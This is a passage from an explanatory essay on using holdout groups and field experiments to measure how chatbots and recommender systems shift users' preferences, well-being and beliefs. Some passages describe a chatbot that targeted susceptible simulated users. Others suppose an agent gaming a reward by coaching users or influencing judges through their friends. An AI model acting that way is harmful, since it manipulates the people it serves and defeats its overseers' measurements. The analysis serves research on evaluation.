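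The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It chose among as many as 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts that invited the chatbot to take over. The share of chosen answers in which the chatbot took over changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from. The reward model therefore didn't have the strong preference for such answers that users' ratings suggested, but it didn't correct for that preference either. The comparison is rough because users rated real conversations and the reward model judged invented ones.

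Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who seek reassurance may give a thumbs-up more readily. The people who leave ratings can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations that were risky rose over time, sharply around June 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 600 complaints about plain mistakes and 20 risky conversations. If a better model halves the complaints, the risky share rises from 2% to 2.9%, although the number of risky conversations hasn't changed.

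Random assignment, which Chai and Meta both used, avoids these problems when a company compares two versions. The comparison can still miss harm to a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, but a test group of 10,000 would include only about seven. If a new version doubled that number to 14, the company couldn't easily distinguish the increase from chance.

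A difference in reactions also cannot show whether the messages improved or the users changed. Meta's users may have given more hearts because they liked the warmer messages from the start, or because weeks of affectionate messages had made them more likely to give hearts to any message. To find out, Meta could have shown both groups the same messages at the end of the test and compared their reactions.

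## Field experiments that compare users with an unexposed group

To tell whether an agent has changed its users, a company needs to know what they would have been like without it. The usual method is to withhold the system, or one feature of it, from a randomly chosen holdout group while everyone else gets it. Random selection means the company can use this group to estimate how the other users would have turned out, on average, without the exposure.

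A holdout group might show that 3% of people like Bob take up conspiracy theories without the system and 8% do with it. The company would then know that the system was converting people, but not which ones. A counterfactual evaluator requires knowing what Bob himself would have wanted without the system, and a holdout group can't show that.

### Holdout groups and ordinary A/B tests

In an ordinary A/B test, two random groups get different versions of a product. According to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, these tests typically last only days or weeks, because longer ones tie up many users and delay the next version. A holdout group can be kept unexposed for months or years, which gives slow effects time to appear.

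Long-term effects can be the opposite of short-term ones. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People have to search more often, so a short test shows more searches, but some users later abandon the search engine. Effects can also grow over time. For 21 months, the music service Pandora varied the number of adverts its listeners heard. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, report that the listeners reacted three times as strongly as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

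A company can also withhold many changes from the same holdout group. Suppose it releases ten updates in a year, and each makes users fonder of flattery by 0.02 standard deviations. If each A/B test can detect only effects above 0.05, the company will miss all ten. At the end of the year, a comparison with the holdout group would show a difference of 0.2, provided the effects add up.

The company has to decide what its holdout group should be unexposed to. Meta could have kept some users on a chatbot that had never trained on hearts. Comparing them with other users would have measured how training on hearts affected users, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all, because both groups would have been using one. Measuring that effect requires a group that doesn't use a chatbot.

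### Why satisfaction scores can mislead

As with the hearts at Meta, a difference in satisfaction between the groups can come from a better product or from changed users. Let $A$ be the old product and $B$ the new one, and let $\theta_H$ and $\theta_E$ be the states of mind of the holdout users and the exposed users. The difference between their scores is

$$R_{\theta_E}(B)-R_{\theta_H}(A)=\big[R_{\theta_H}(B)-R_{\theta_H}(A)\big]+\big[R_{\theta_E}(B)-R_{\theta_H}(B)\big].$$

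The first bracket measures how much the product improved, as judged by people it hasn't influenced. The second measures how much the users changed, because it compares two groups' scores for the same product.

Suppose a company has many users like Bob, and the new product shows conspiracy content. Exposed users score it at 100, while holdout users score the old product at 10, so the new one seems better by 90 points. But holdout users would give the new product −100. The sum is therefore

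$$90=(-110)+200.$$

The product got 110 points worse by the users' original standards. The company sees an improvement because exposure raised the scores users gave conspiracy content by 200 points.

A survey can also miss a real improvement. Suppose holdout users rate an old translation program 4 stars out of 5 and would rate a much better one 4.8. People who have used the better program for a year may also rate it 4, because they have come to expect good translations and notice smaller errors. The survey then shows no improvement, although the new program is 0.8 stars better by the standards people had before they used it.

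### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) of Google describe a way to measure the change in users separately. They wanted to know whether people who saw a lot of poor adverts on the search page learned to ignore adverts in general. They couldn't just count clicks during the experiment, because users who see more adverts have more to click on. This direct effect also varied with the season and with other updates to the system, often by more than the slow change in users they were looking for. They say they found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

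They changed the experiment instead:

1. Both groups get the same treatment for a while, which checks that the random assignment has worked.
2. One group gets the new treatment and the other keeps the old one, usually for about three months.
3. Both groups get the same treatment again. If one group now clicks less than the other, the cause must be what its members experienced in the previous step.

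These results arrive only after the treatment has ended, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a design that tracks the change as it happens. Each day they drew a new random group from a large pool of users on the old treatment and gave it the new treatment for that day only. They compared this group with users who had been on the new treatment from the start. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, but only the long-term users were used to it.

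Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, write the result on day $t$ as

$$\hat\delta(t)=T_0^{\,t}-T_t^{\,t},$$

where $T_0^{\,t}$ is the average for people who have had the new version since day 0 and $T_t^{\,t}$ is the average for people who get it for the first time on day $t$. If long-standing users click 8 times a day and new ones click 10 times, experience with the product has reduced clicking by 2. This difference corresponds to the second bracket in the formula for satisfaction scores. Simionato and colleagues also compare people who start on different days. In their simulations, this halved the width of the confidence interval compared with the Google method.

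Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to Google's advertising system. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, which lets researchers estimate the final change before it is complete. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that seeing or clicking good adverts made people more willing to click in future, while poor adverts led them to ignore adverts.

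In response to these results, Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after a click, and later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Short A/B tests might have favoured showing more adverts.

This is strong evidence that the method can detect real changes in users. But clicks on adverts are much simpler than a person's opinions. The method also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. For example, someone who ignores adverts after seeing many poor ones has learned something useful.

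If the method were applied to a chatbot that remembers past conversations, giving both groups the same model wouldn't give them the same treatment, because the model would answer long-standing users differently. Developers could switch off its memory during the comparison, or ask everyone to rate the same replies. Reading a few replies might influence the holdout users slightly, but probably much less than months of conversation would.

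The timing of the measurement also matters, because Bob loses his taste for conspiracy theories after one step without them. If the company switches everyone back to the old product, exposed users will score it at −100 at first and holdout users at 10, but one step later both groups will score it at 10. Developers would miss this change in preferences if they measured too late, but they could find out how long it lasts by measuring repeatedly.

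### People who stop using the product

A comparison of current users can also mislead because unhappy people leave. Suppose 1,000 people receive a new chatbot, and half would rate it 5 and half 3, for an average of 4. If the chatbot drives away 300 of the less satisfied half before the survey, the average among the remaining 700 rises to 4.4.

Simionato and colleagues simulated this for a streaming service that inserts adverts between programmes. They started with two weeks of click records from 41,768 real users, then added an artificial rise in clicks that faded over time and made people in the advert group more likely to leave. In a standard analysis of the first week, the effect on clicks was +0.32. The estimated long-run effect among people who stayed was only +0.02, and estimated total clicks per user over the rest of their time on the service fell by 0.70 because so many left. The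 researchers chose these effects, so the simulation doesn't show how often real products have them, but it does show that a company should count everyone it assigned to each group, including those who left.

### How small an effect a holdout group can detect

Even a very large experiment can miss serious harm to a small group. Suppose a service has a million users, holds out 1% of them, and measures everyone's well-being. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of well-being between users. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is

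$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{10{,}000}+\frac{1}{990{,}000}}\approx0.01\,\sigma.$$

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the other 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of passing that threshold. The smallest average effect that the service can reliably detect is therefore about 0.028 standard deviations, which is less than half a point on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15.

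Now suppose the chatbot has no effect on 98% of users and lowers the well-being of the other 2% by half a standard deviation. This is a substantial harm to almost 20,000 people, but the average falls by only

$$0.02\times0.5=0.01$$

standard deviations. The experiment has about a 17% chance of detecting it. A chatbot that targeted a few susceptible people, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did with simulated users, could easily do this much damage without the company noticing.

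If the company can identify the vulnerable 2%, it can compare them separately. It would have about 200 of them in the holdout group and 19,800 among the exposed users, and could detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. It would almost certainly notice a harm of 0.5. The table shows how this depends on the size of the holdout group, with effects in standard deviations:

| Share of a million users held out | Smallest detectable average effect | Smallest detectable effect on a known 2% |
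|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.013 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.04 |

To detect the average fall of 0.01 without knowing who was vulnerable, the company would have to hold out about 86,000 people instead of 10,000.

The company doesn't have to identify vulnerable users perfectly, and could flag a larger group that includes all of them. Flagging more people lowers the average harm in the group but makes the comparison more precise. With 1% held out, the company could still detect the harm if it flagged up to about one user in eight. If it flagged one in five, the average harm among them would be 0.05, which is below the smallest detectable effect of 0.063.

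However, the company must flag people using information from before the exposure. If it looked for users who now talk about conspiracy theories, it would find people the system had converted in the exposed group, but people who had come to those theories on their own in the holdout group. Because these are different kinds of people, comparing them would show little about what the system did.

The company may also not know which trait makes people vulnerable. It could try 20 traits, such as age or loneliness, but at the usual 5% level, on average one of the 20 comparisons would seem significant by chance. A stricter threshold solves this but makes the test somewhat less sensitive. With the standard correction for 20 comparisons, the smallest detectable effect on a known 2% rises from 0.20 to about 0.27, still well below the harm of 0.5.

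### Nine years without adverts on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout group of users who get no adverts in their news feed, one of the longest-running groups of its kind. It contained 0.5% of users when Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied it in 2022. According to a revised version of their paper (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025), Facebook uses each new user's ID number to assign them to a group at random, and they stay in that group for as long as they use Facebook. The holdout users have therefore never seen adverts in the feed, though they may see a few elsewhere on the site.

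The researchers invited users in 13 countries to a survey and offered each respondent a single sum, between $5 and $100, to stop using Facebook for a month. They later made some of the offers for real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. They used the share who refused each sum to estimate the median price, at which half would agree.

The final sample contained 53,083 people. The median price was $31.95 for users without adverts and $31.04 for users with them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adverts ran from a fall of $3.06 to a rise of $1.25, and the study could reliably have detected a difference of $3.18. Any effect on the median is therefore probably less than a tenth of what people think Facebook is worth. But users with adverts had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. The researchers suggest that adverts may draw people away to other sites,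 which would make time spent a poor measure of Facebook's value to its users.

Offering people money to go a month without Facebook has an advantage over asking for a star rating, since both groups compare Facebook with the same alternative. But each group was still judging the version it was used to. If adverts make Facebook worse but people stop minding them after years of exposure, the two effects could cancel out. Facebook could separate them by briefly removing the adverts for everyone and repeating the offer. The researchers also mention that the annoyance of some adverts could offset the usefulness of others.

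The median also barely reflects effects on small groups. If adverts made Facebook worthless to 2% of users, the median would hardly change, because half of people would still ask for about $31 or more.

Non-response can also bias the comparison. Among people who saw the survey invitation, 3.1% of those without adverts completed it, compared with 2.4% of those with adverts. Respondents in the two groups may therefore have differed in ways that the researchers' weighting didn't correct. Low response also makes small effects harder to detect. If only 3% of users answered the well-being questionnaire in the earlier example, the company would have about 300 answers from its holdout group, and the smallest detectable average effect would rise from 0.028 to 0.16 standard deviations.

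Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta during the study. They point out that the study shows what happens when one person stops seeing adverts while everyone else still sees them. If nobody saw adverts, the products on sale, their prices and Facebook itself might all be different.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Most services have no group that has never used them, so researchers sometimes pay people to stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018. An early version with the same title says they asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts. According to City A.M.'s *Every day, we vote with our clicks that we value Facebook*, the researchers took those who would accept $102 or less and paid one group to deactivate for a month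 while the other carried on as usual.

People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and they reported greater well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than people who had stayed on it.

They also valued Facebook less. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the price they would accept for deactivating fell by 14%, so someone who had wanted $100 would now take $86. By then both groups could use the same Facebook, so this result is similar to Google's measurements after the end of a treatment. The people who had been away had changed their judgment of the service, which had not become worse for them.

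Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to people. This is plausible, since the people who stopped using it also felt better. But their lower price could mean that they had discovered they didn't need Facebook, or had lost a habit they used to enjoy. As with Bob and Charlie, the change alone doesn't show which judgment is better. The experiment also left out everyone who wanted more than $102, who may include the people Facebook has affected most.

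### Switching a feed algorithm off and on

Experiments that create a comparison group by taking a system away from people who already have it are hard to interpret, because four weeks without the system may not undo the effects of years of use.

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiments of this kind with Meta during the 2020 US election. They studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some users got a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the others kept their usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. Users with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

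It would be easy to conclude that the algorithms don't affect people's politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, show why this doesn't follow. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, chosen at random. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. Of the participants, 4,965 completed the final survey. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

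| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current events combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |

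Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. If the effects had been equal and opposite, switching it off would have lowered the combined measure by 0.12. Instead the measure rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

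The accounts that people followed help explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched it on were more likely to follow such accounts. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts by conservative accounts were then 60% more common in the chronological feeds these people saw, or would have seen, than in the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting throughout. Someone who turns the algorithm off still sees posts from the accounts it led them to follow. Deactivating Facebook removes those posts too, which may be why deactivation had political effects when changing the feed did not.

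No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the experiment didn't directly test whether its effects on a given person last. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who hadn't, for example in how much they want to control what they see. The result remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. Some chronological users had probably used the algorithmic feed in earlier years, so the group wasn't strictly unexposed.

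Even with these caveats, the experiment weakens the argument that the null result at Meta shows the algorithms are harmless. Guess and colleagues compared people who had all been exposed to the algorithms, some of whom then had a break from them. If an agent changes people in lasting ways, both groups in such a comparison will carry the change, and the difference between them will be close to zero. A company that wants an unexposed group should therefore create it before launch, or assign people as they join, as Facebook did with its adverts.

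### Trials of chatbots

Few of the randomised experiments with chatbots had an unexposed group. Han and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues all compared one version of a chatbot with another. Such trials can show which version is better for people, but if both versions made users equally impatient with disagreement, the comparison would show no difference.

A larger trial from 2025 also had no unexposed group. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks in nine groups, which differed in whether people typed or spoke to it and in what they were supposed to talk about. The researchers could compare voice with text, or personal conversations with impersonal ones, but they couldn't tell whether a change that appeared in all nine groups was due to ChatGPT or would have happened anyway. People who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier at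 the end, but lonely people may also be more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

The experiment in which a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments also lacked a group that didn't use a chatbot. But participants rated the same scenarios before and after the conversations, so differences in the scenarios couldn't explain a change in their ratings.

In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat mental illness, researchers at Dartmouth College gave 106 adults access for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list as the unexposed group. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more among the people who used Therabot. The people on the waiting list knew they didn't have access, which may have affected how they described their symptoms, and some may have used other chatbots.

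The Therabot trial measured symptoms, so it shows whether the chatbot helped people but not whether it changed what they want from a therapist. Because the trial had a waiting-list group, the researchers could have tested this fairly easily. At the end, they could have shown both groups the same replies to a patient, some comforting and some challenging, and asked which they preferred. If the people who had used Therabot liked the comforting replies more than the people on the waiting list did, four weeks with the chatbot would have changed how they judged replies.

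## Limits of holdout groups and their use as a reward or release test

A waiting list can keep about a hundred people away from one chatbot for four weeks. A company will have more trouble measuring its system's effects on millions of people over several years, because the people it holds out can find similar systems elsewhere and have friends who use the company's system.

### Effects that reach the holdout group

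Suppose again that a system raises the share of people like Bob who take up conspiracy theories from 3% to 8%. If these people send videos to friends in the holdout group, the rate there may rise to 6%, and the company will measure an effect of two percentage points instead of five. Statisticians call this interference. Small holdout groups are especially prone to this problem, since nearly all of their members' friends use the system.

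Effects that spread through friends can be larger than direct ones. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe an experiment in which American Facebook users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The experiment produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends.

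Users with no connection to the holdout group can also affect it, because recommenders usually learn from everyone's clicks. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new algorithm that gets its users to engage with recent posts. The old algorithm learns from the same data, so what it shows the control group changes too. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Brennan, Lin and colleagues found signs of this in a test that gave some countries an algorithm favouring recent content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with recent content was higher in those where people had already been consuming content similar to that consumed in the test countries.

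What a recommender learns during an experiment can affect users' behavior after the experiment ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a video platform that showed randomly chosen users late-night clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterwards. The researchers attribute the lasting effect to the recommender having learned that these users liked celebrity videos.

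### Holdout users who don't stay unexposed

People in a holdout group can also get around the restriction. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 84% of the participants who were offered an AI assistant used it, and an estimated 13% of the control group used AI they found elsewhere. The groups differed in AI use by only 71 percentage points, so if AI raised each user's score by 10 points, the average scores would differ by 7.1. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in scores by 0.71, if they have measured AI use accurately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring it with activity logs and browser extensions. A company can log the use of its own chatbot, but it may not know if its holdout users have switched to a competitor's.

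In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Even so, about 19% of the two-week participants who finished had used AI when they shouldn't have. Loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group.

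Participants also dropped out unevenly. The final survey reached 85.9% of the two-week group but only 74.3% of the one-day group, which had been promised a much smaller bonus. Dropout could explain the whole effect if the extra people who left the one-day group would have become less lonely than those who stayed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which seems unlikely. But a gap of 0.1 would make the effect statistically insignificant. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, although such adjustments can use only traits that researchers have measured.

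Some people will refuse to join a holdout group. METR (2026) paid software developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR concluded that its data probably understated how much AI speeds developers up. A holdout group of volunteers would have a similar bias if the people who depended most on a chatbot refused to give it up.

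### The dispute over the 2020 election experiment

The comparison system can change during a study. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a Facebook experiment in which the control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in that feed than in the newest-first feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

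If the emergency changes caused that whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm's share would have been about 22% below that of the newest-first feed, instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the fall overlapped with only about seven of the study's thirteen weeks. The criticism is mainly about what people saw. It doesn't show that the normal algorithm changes political attitudes, but it does mean that the experiment partly tested an unusually cautious version of it. The dates and exact effects of most of the changes are still not public. A company running its own holdout could avoid this problem by freezing the control version, or at least recording every change to it.

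### When nobody is unexposed

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that social media is now so common that researchers can hardly find non-users who resemble the general population. Zhao and colleagues expect AI assistants to become harder to study for the same reason. Researchers can still take a service away from its users, but the experiment with X's feed suggests that removing a service may not undo its effects. The effects of a short break can even be the opposite of the long-term effects. For example, smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear.

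A holdout group of people who have never used a chatbot still lives among people who have. If chatbots made a whole country less tolerant of disagreement, the holdout group would grow up with the same arguments, newspapers and politicians as everyone else. Comparing the group with chatbot users in that country would miss most of the change.

### Partial repairs

Researchers can reduce interference by assigning whole clusters of connected people, such as towns, to the same version. Most of a holdout user's friends are then in the holdout group too. The cost is precision, because people in the same town tend to be alike. If each town has $m$ people, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people from the same town, the variance of the comparison grows by a factor of

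$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is about 11. In a service with a million users, a holdout group of 10,000 people chosen individually could detect an average effect as small as 0.028 standard deviations. If those people came from ten whole towns, the smallest detectable effect would be at least 0.09 standard deviations.

To address the problem of shared data, Brennan and colleagues consider training each algorithm only on data from its own users. However, algorithms usually perform worse when trained on less data, so one trained on a 1% holdout group might lose the comparison for that reason alone. A company can avoid this imbalance by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

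Another option is to withhold the system from everyone during randomly chosen periods. Nobody's friends are then using it during those periods, but effects can carry over from one period to the next. This might work for Bob, who loses his taste for conspiracy theories after one step, but not for anyone whose tastes have changed permanently.

Researchers can also model the spillover. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates changes to a feed on a real follower network and estimates how the effects grow with the share of users reached. The model doesn't pass effects from one user to another or from month to month, so it leaves out slow changes in what people post and whom they follow.

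On some platforms, many of the accounts may belong to AI agents, which react differently from people. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, estimate the effect on people without knowing which accounts are human or who influences whom:

1. A classifier gives each account a probability of being human.
2. The platform assigns the treatment at random and increases the share of accounts that get it over time.
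3. The researchers form groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans and in how much treatment they received.
4. They fit one equation to the average outcomes of all the groups.
5. They use it to predict human outcomes if every account were treated and if none were.

The equation for the average outcome of group $S$ at time $t$ is

$$\nu_t^S=q^S(\delta_H+\tau_H\pi_t^S)+(1-q^S)(\delta_A+\tau_A\pi_t^S)+\bar\alpha\pi_t+\bar\beta\nu_{t-1}+\bar\gamma\pi_t\nu_{t-1}.$$

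Here $q^S$ is the group's expected share of humans, $\pi_t^S$ is the treated share of the group, and $\pi_t$ is the treated share of the whole platform. The $\delta$ terms are the starting levels for humans ($H$) and AI accounts ($A$), and the $\tau$ terms are the direct effects of treatment. The last three terms describe the spillover, which depends on the platform's previous average outcome, $\nu_{t-1}$.

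Overman and colleagues tested this on a simulated dating site with 100 human and 100 AI accounts. The treatment, a success story in the feed, raised engagement by 0.505 actions per round among the humans and lowered it by 0.418 among the AI accounts. These effects nearly cancelled out, so methods that didn't separate the groups found almost nothing. With a classifier that misjudged about 2% of accounts, the new method's average error was 0.037. But a language model played the humans too, with instructions to be optimistic, while the AI accounts had instructions to be cynical. The simulation therefore tests the statistical method but doesn't show how real people would react.

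### Results that arrive too late

By the time a year-long comparison ends, the company has already replaced the models it measured. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and Cursor can release a new model every five hours. METR found in early 2025 that AI made experienced developers 19% slower, but a year later it thought AI was probably helping them more than that figure suggested.

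The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms continuously run holdout experiments lasting 12 months or longer, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. Such an experiment would evaluate a year's releases together, so it could show that a company's way of choosing updates was harming people, but not which update was responsible or whether the next one was safe.

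To get answers sooner, companies use surrogate outcomes, short-term measures that stand in for long-term ones. They might learn from past experiments how users' first month predicts their well-being a year later, and then judge a new version after one month. This works only if the version affects later well-being entirely through what they measured in the first month, and if the old relationship still holds. Suppose that in past updates, each extra percentage point of thumbs-up ratings went with a gain of 0.01 standard deviations in well-being, because both came from fewer mistakes. If a flattering update raised thumbs-up ratings by five points, the company would forecast a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, even if the update made people worse off.

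Researchers can also reuse an old trial. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, consider medical software that alerts doctors to patients in danger. A cluster trial assigns each hospital at random to one of several models or to none. When developers build a new model, they check what it would have done for the trial's patients:

1. Where it would have stayed silent, they use the results of similar patients for whom there was no alert. This assumes that doctors act as usual when a model is silent.
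2. Where it would have raised an alert that a trialled model also raised, they use the results of that alert. If the trialled model was less accurate, these results give a lower bound, because doctors should respond at least as well to a model they have more reason to trust. A more accurate trialled model gives an upper bound.
3. Where no trialled model gave the same output for such patients, they assume the worst possible result for the lower bound and the best possible one for the upper bound.

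Suppose a new model is as accurate as a trialled one and gives the same output for 90% of patients, and 80% of those patients survived in the trial. Survival under the new model must then be between 72% and 82%. Chen and Oberst recommend including several different models in the trial, which covers more cases and lets researchers test the assumptions. Their simulation also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to survival. Survival was 48% with a new model that predicted disease correctly for 62.5% of patients, but 71% with one that did so for only 47.5%. Many of the more accurate model's alerts were for obvious cases, where an alert did little good.

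*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) likewise reuses old results where the old and new models agree, so a trial needs fewer new participants.

These methods work less well for chatbots, because a user's preferences depend on a long series of replies. Even if two versions gave equivalent replies 99% of the time, only about 37% of 100-reply histories would match throughout. The old trial would provide no direct evidence about the rest, and the bounds would be too wide to be useful.

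### Blocking a release

A company could use a holdout group to decide whether to release a new version widely:

1. The company and an outside body agree on the outcomes that matter, such as loneliness or belief in false claims, and on the largest acceptable harm.
2. The company gives the new version to randomly chosen people and keeps others unexposed.
3. After an agreed period, researchers measure both groups in the same way, including people who stopped using the product.
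4. The company releases the version only if the results rule out a harm above the limit.

Step 4 matters because a small study often finds no significant difference even when a version is harmful. Suppose the limit is 0.05 standard deviations. With 10,000 people held out of a million, the margin of error is about 0.02, so a version with a measured harm of 0.02 would pass and one with 0.04 would fail. If only 3% of each group answered the survey, the margin would be about 0.11, and even a version with no measured harm would fail.

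The agreed outcomes also have to distinguish good changes from bad ones, because a rule against any difference between the groups would block a tutor who made pupils like geometry more.

Once releases depend on the test, developers have a reason to find versions that pass it. A version whose true harm is at the limit will pass by luck 2.5% of the time. If developers try 20 such versions in separate tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Developers may also reduce loneliness and false beliefs, which the test measures, while worsening something it doesn't measure, such as users' patience with their families.

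Interference makes this worse, because a version can pass by also affecting the holdout group. When Bob's fellow converts passed conspiracy theories on to their friends, the measured effect fell from five points to two. With a limit of three points, a version whose influence spread like this would pass, while one that affected only its own users would fail. Repeated selection could therefore favour versions whose influence spreads most easily, even if nobody intended it.

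### Rewarding an agent with unexposed people's verdicts

Developers could also use the holdout group as a separate evaluator:

1. They keep a random group of people away from the agent.
2. After several months, with users' consent, they collect evidence of how exposed and unexposed people are doing, such as interviews about their work, friendships and beliefs.
3. Members of the holdout group compare pairs of people, one exposed and one not, without knowing which is which, and say who is doing better.
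4. The developers train a reward model to predict these verdicts from users' conversations with the agent, and train the agent on its scores.

Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories would no longer increase the agent's reward unless the judges shared it. The judges would also see consequences that a paid rater reading a transcript would miss.

The verdicts would be very noisy, however, because a chatbot is only one influence on a person's life. If an improved version made judges prefer its users 51% of the time instead of 50%, developers would need about 20,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would also have to wait months for each round, and the reward model would have to identify which of thousands of messages had helped.

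Training on the verdicts would teach the agent to produce whatever impresses the judges. The agent might coach users to sound cheerful in interviews, or influence the judges through the judges' friends. Developers could keep some outcomes out of training as a check, but if they revised the agent until it did well on those outcomes too, the outcomes would become another target.

### Estimating unexposed preferences from logs

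Some of this evaluation can be done before anyone is exposed to the new system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use records of past recommendations and clicks to estimate what users would come to prefer under a recommender they have never used.

They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and an item of content as another list, $x$. The item's value to the user is $u_t^\top x$, which is high when the two lists match. They assume that users are more likely to choose items they value more, according to a known formula. They then train a network to infer preferences from a user's history, adjusting it until the inferred preferences predict the user's next choices well.

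A new recommender can be tested by simulating it one step at a time. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences, the recommender offers some items, and the formula predicts the user's choice, which is added to the history before the next step. If the recommender offers items at random, the simulation gives a rough estimate of how preferences would develop without a recommender's influence, although random content is a debatable baseline.

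The researchers then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores, which value each chosen item by the user's current preferences, by their initial ones, and by those they would have had with random recommendations. This combines a fixed and a counterfactual evaluator with ordinary engagement. They compared it with training on engagement alone, using simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

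| Items valued by | Engagement only, trained on true users | All three scores, trained on true users | Engagement only, trained on learned model | All three scores, trained on learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

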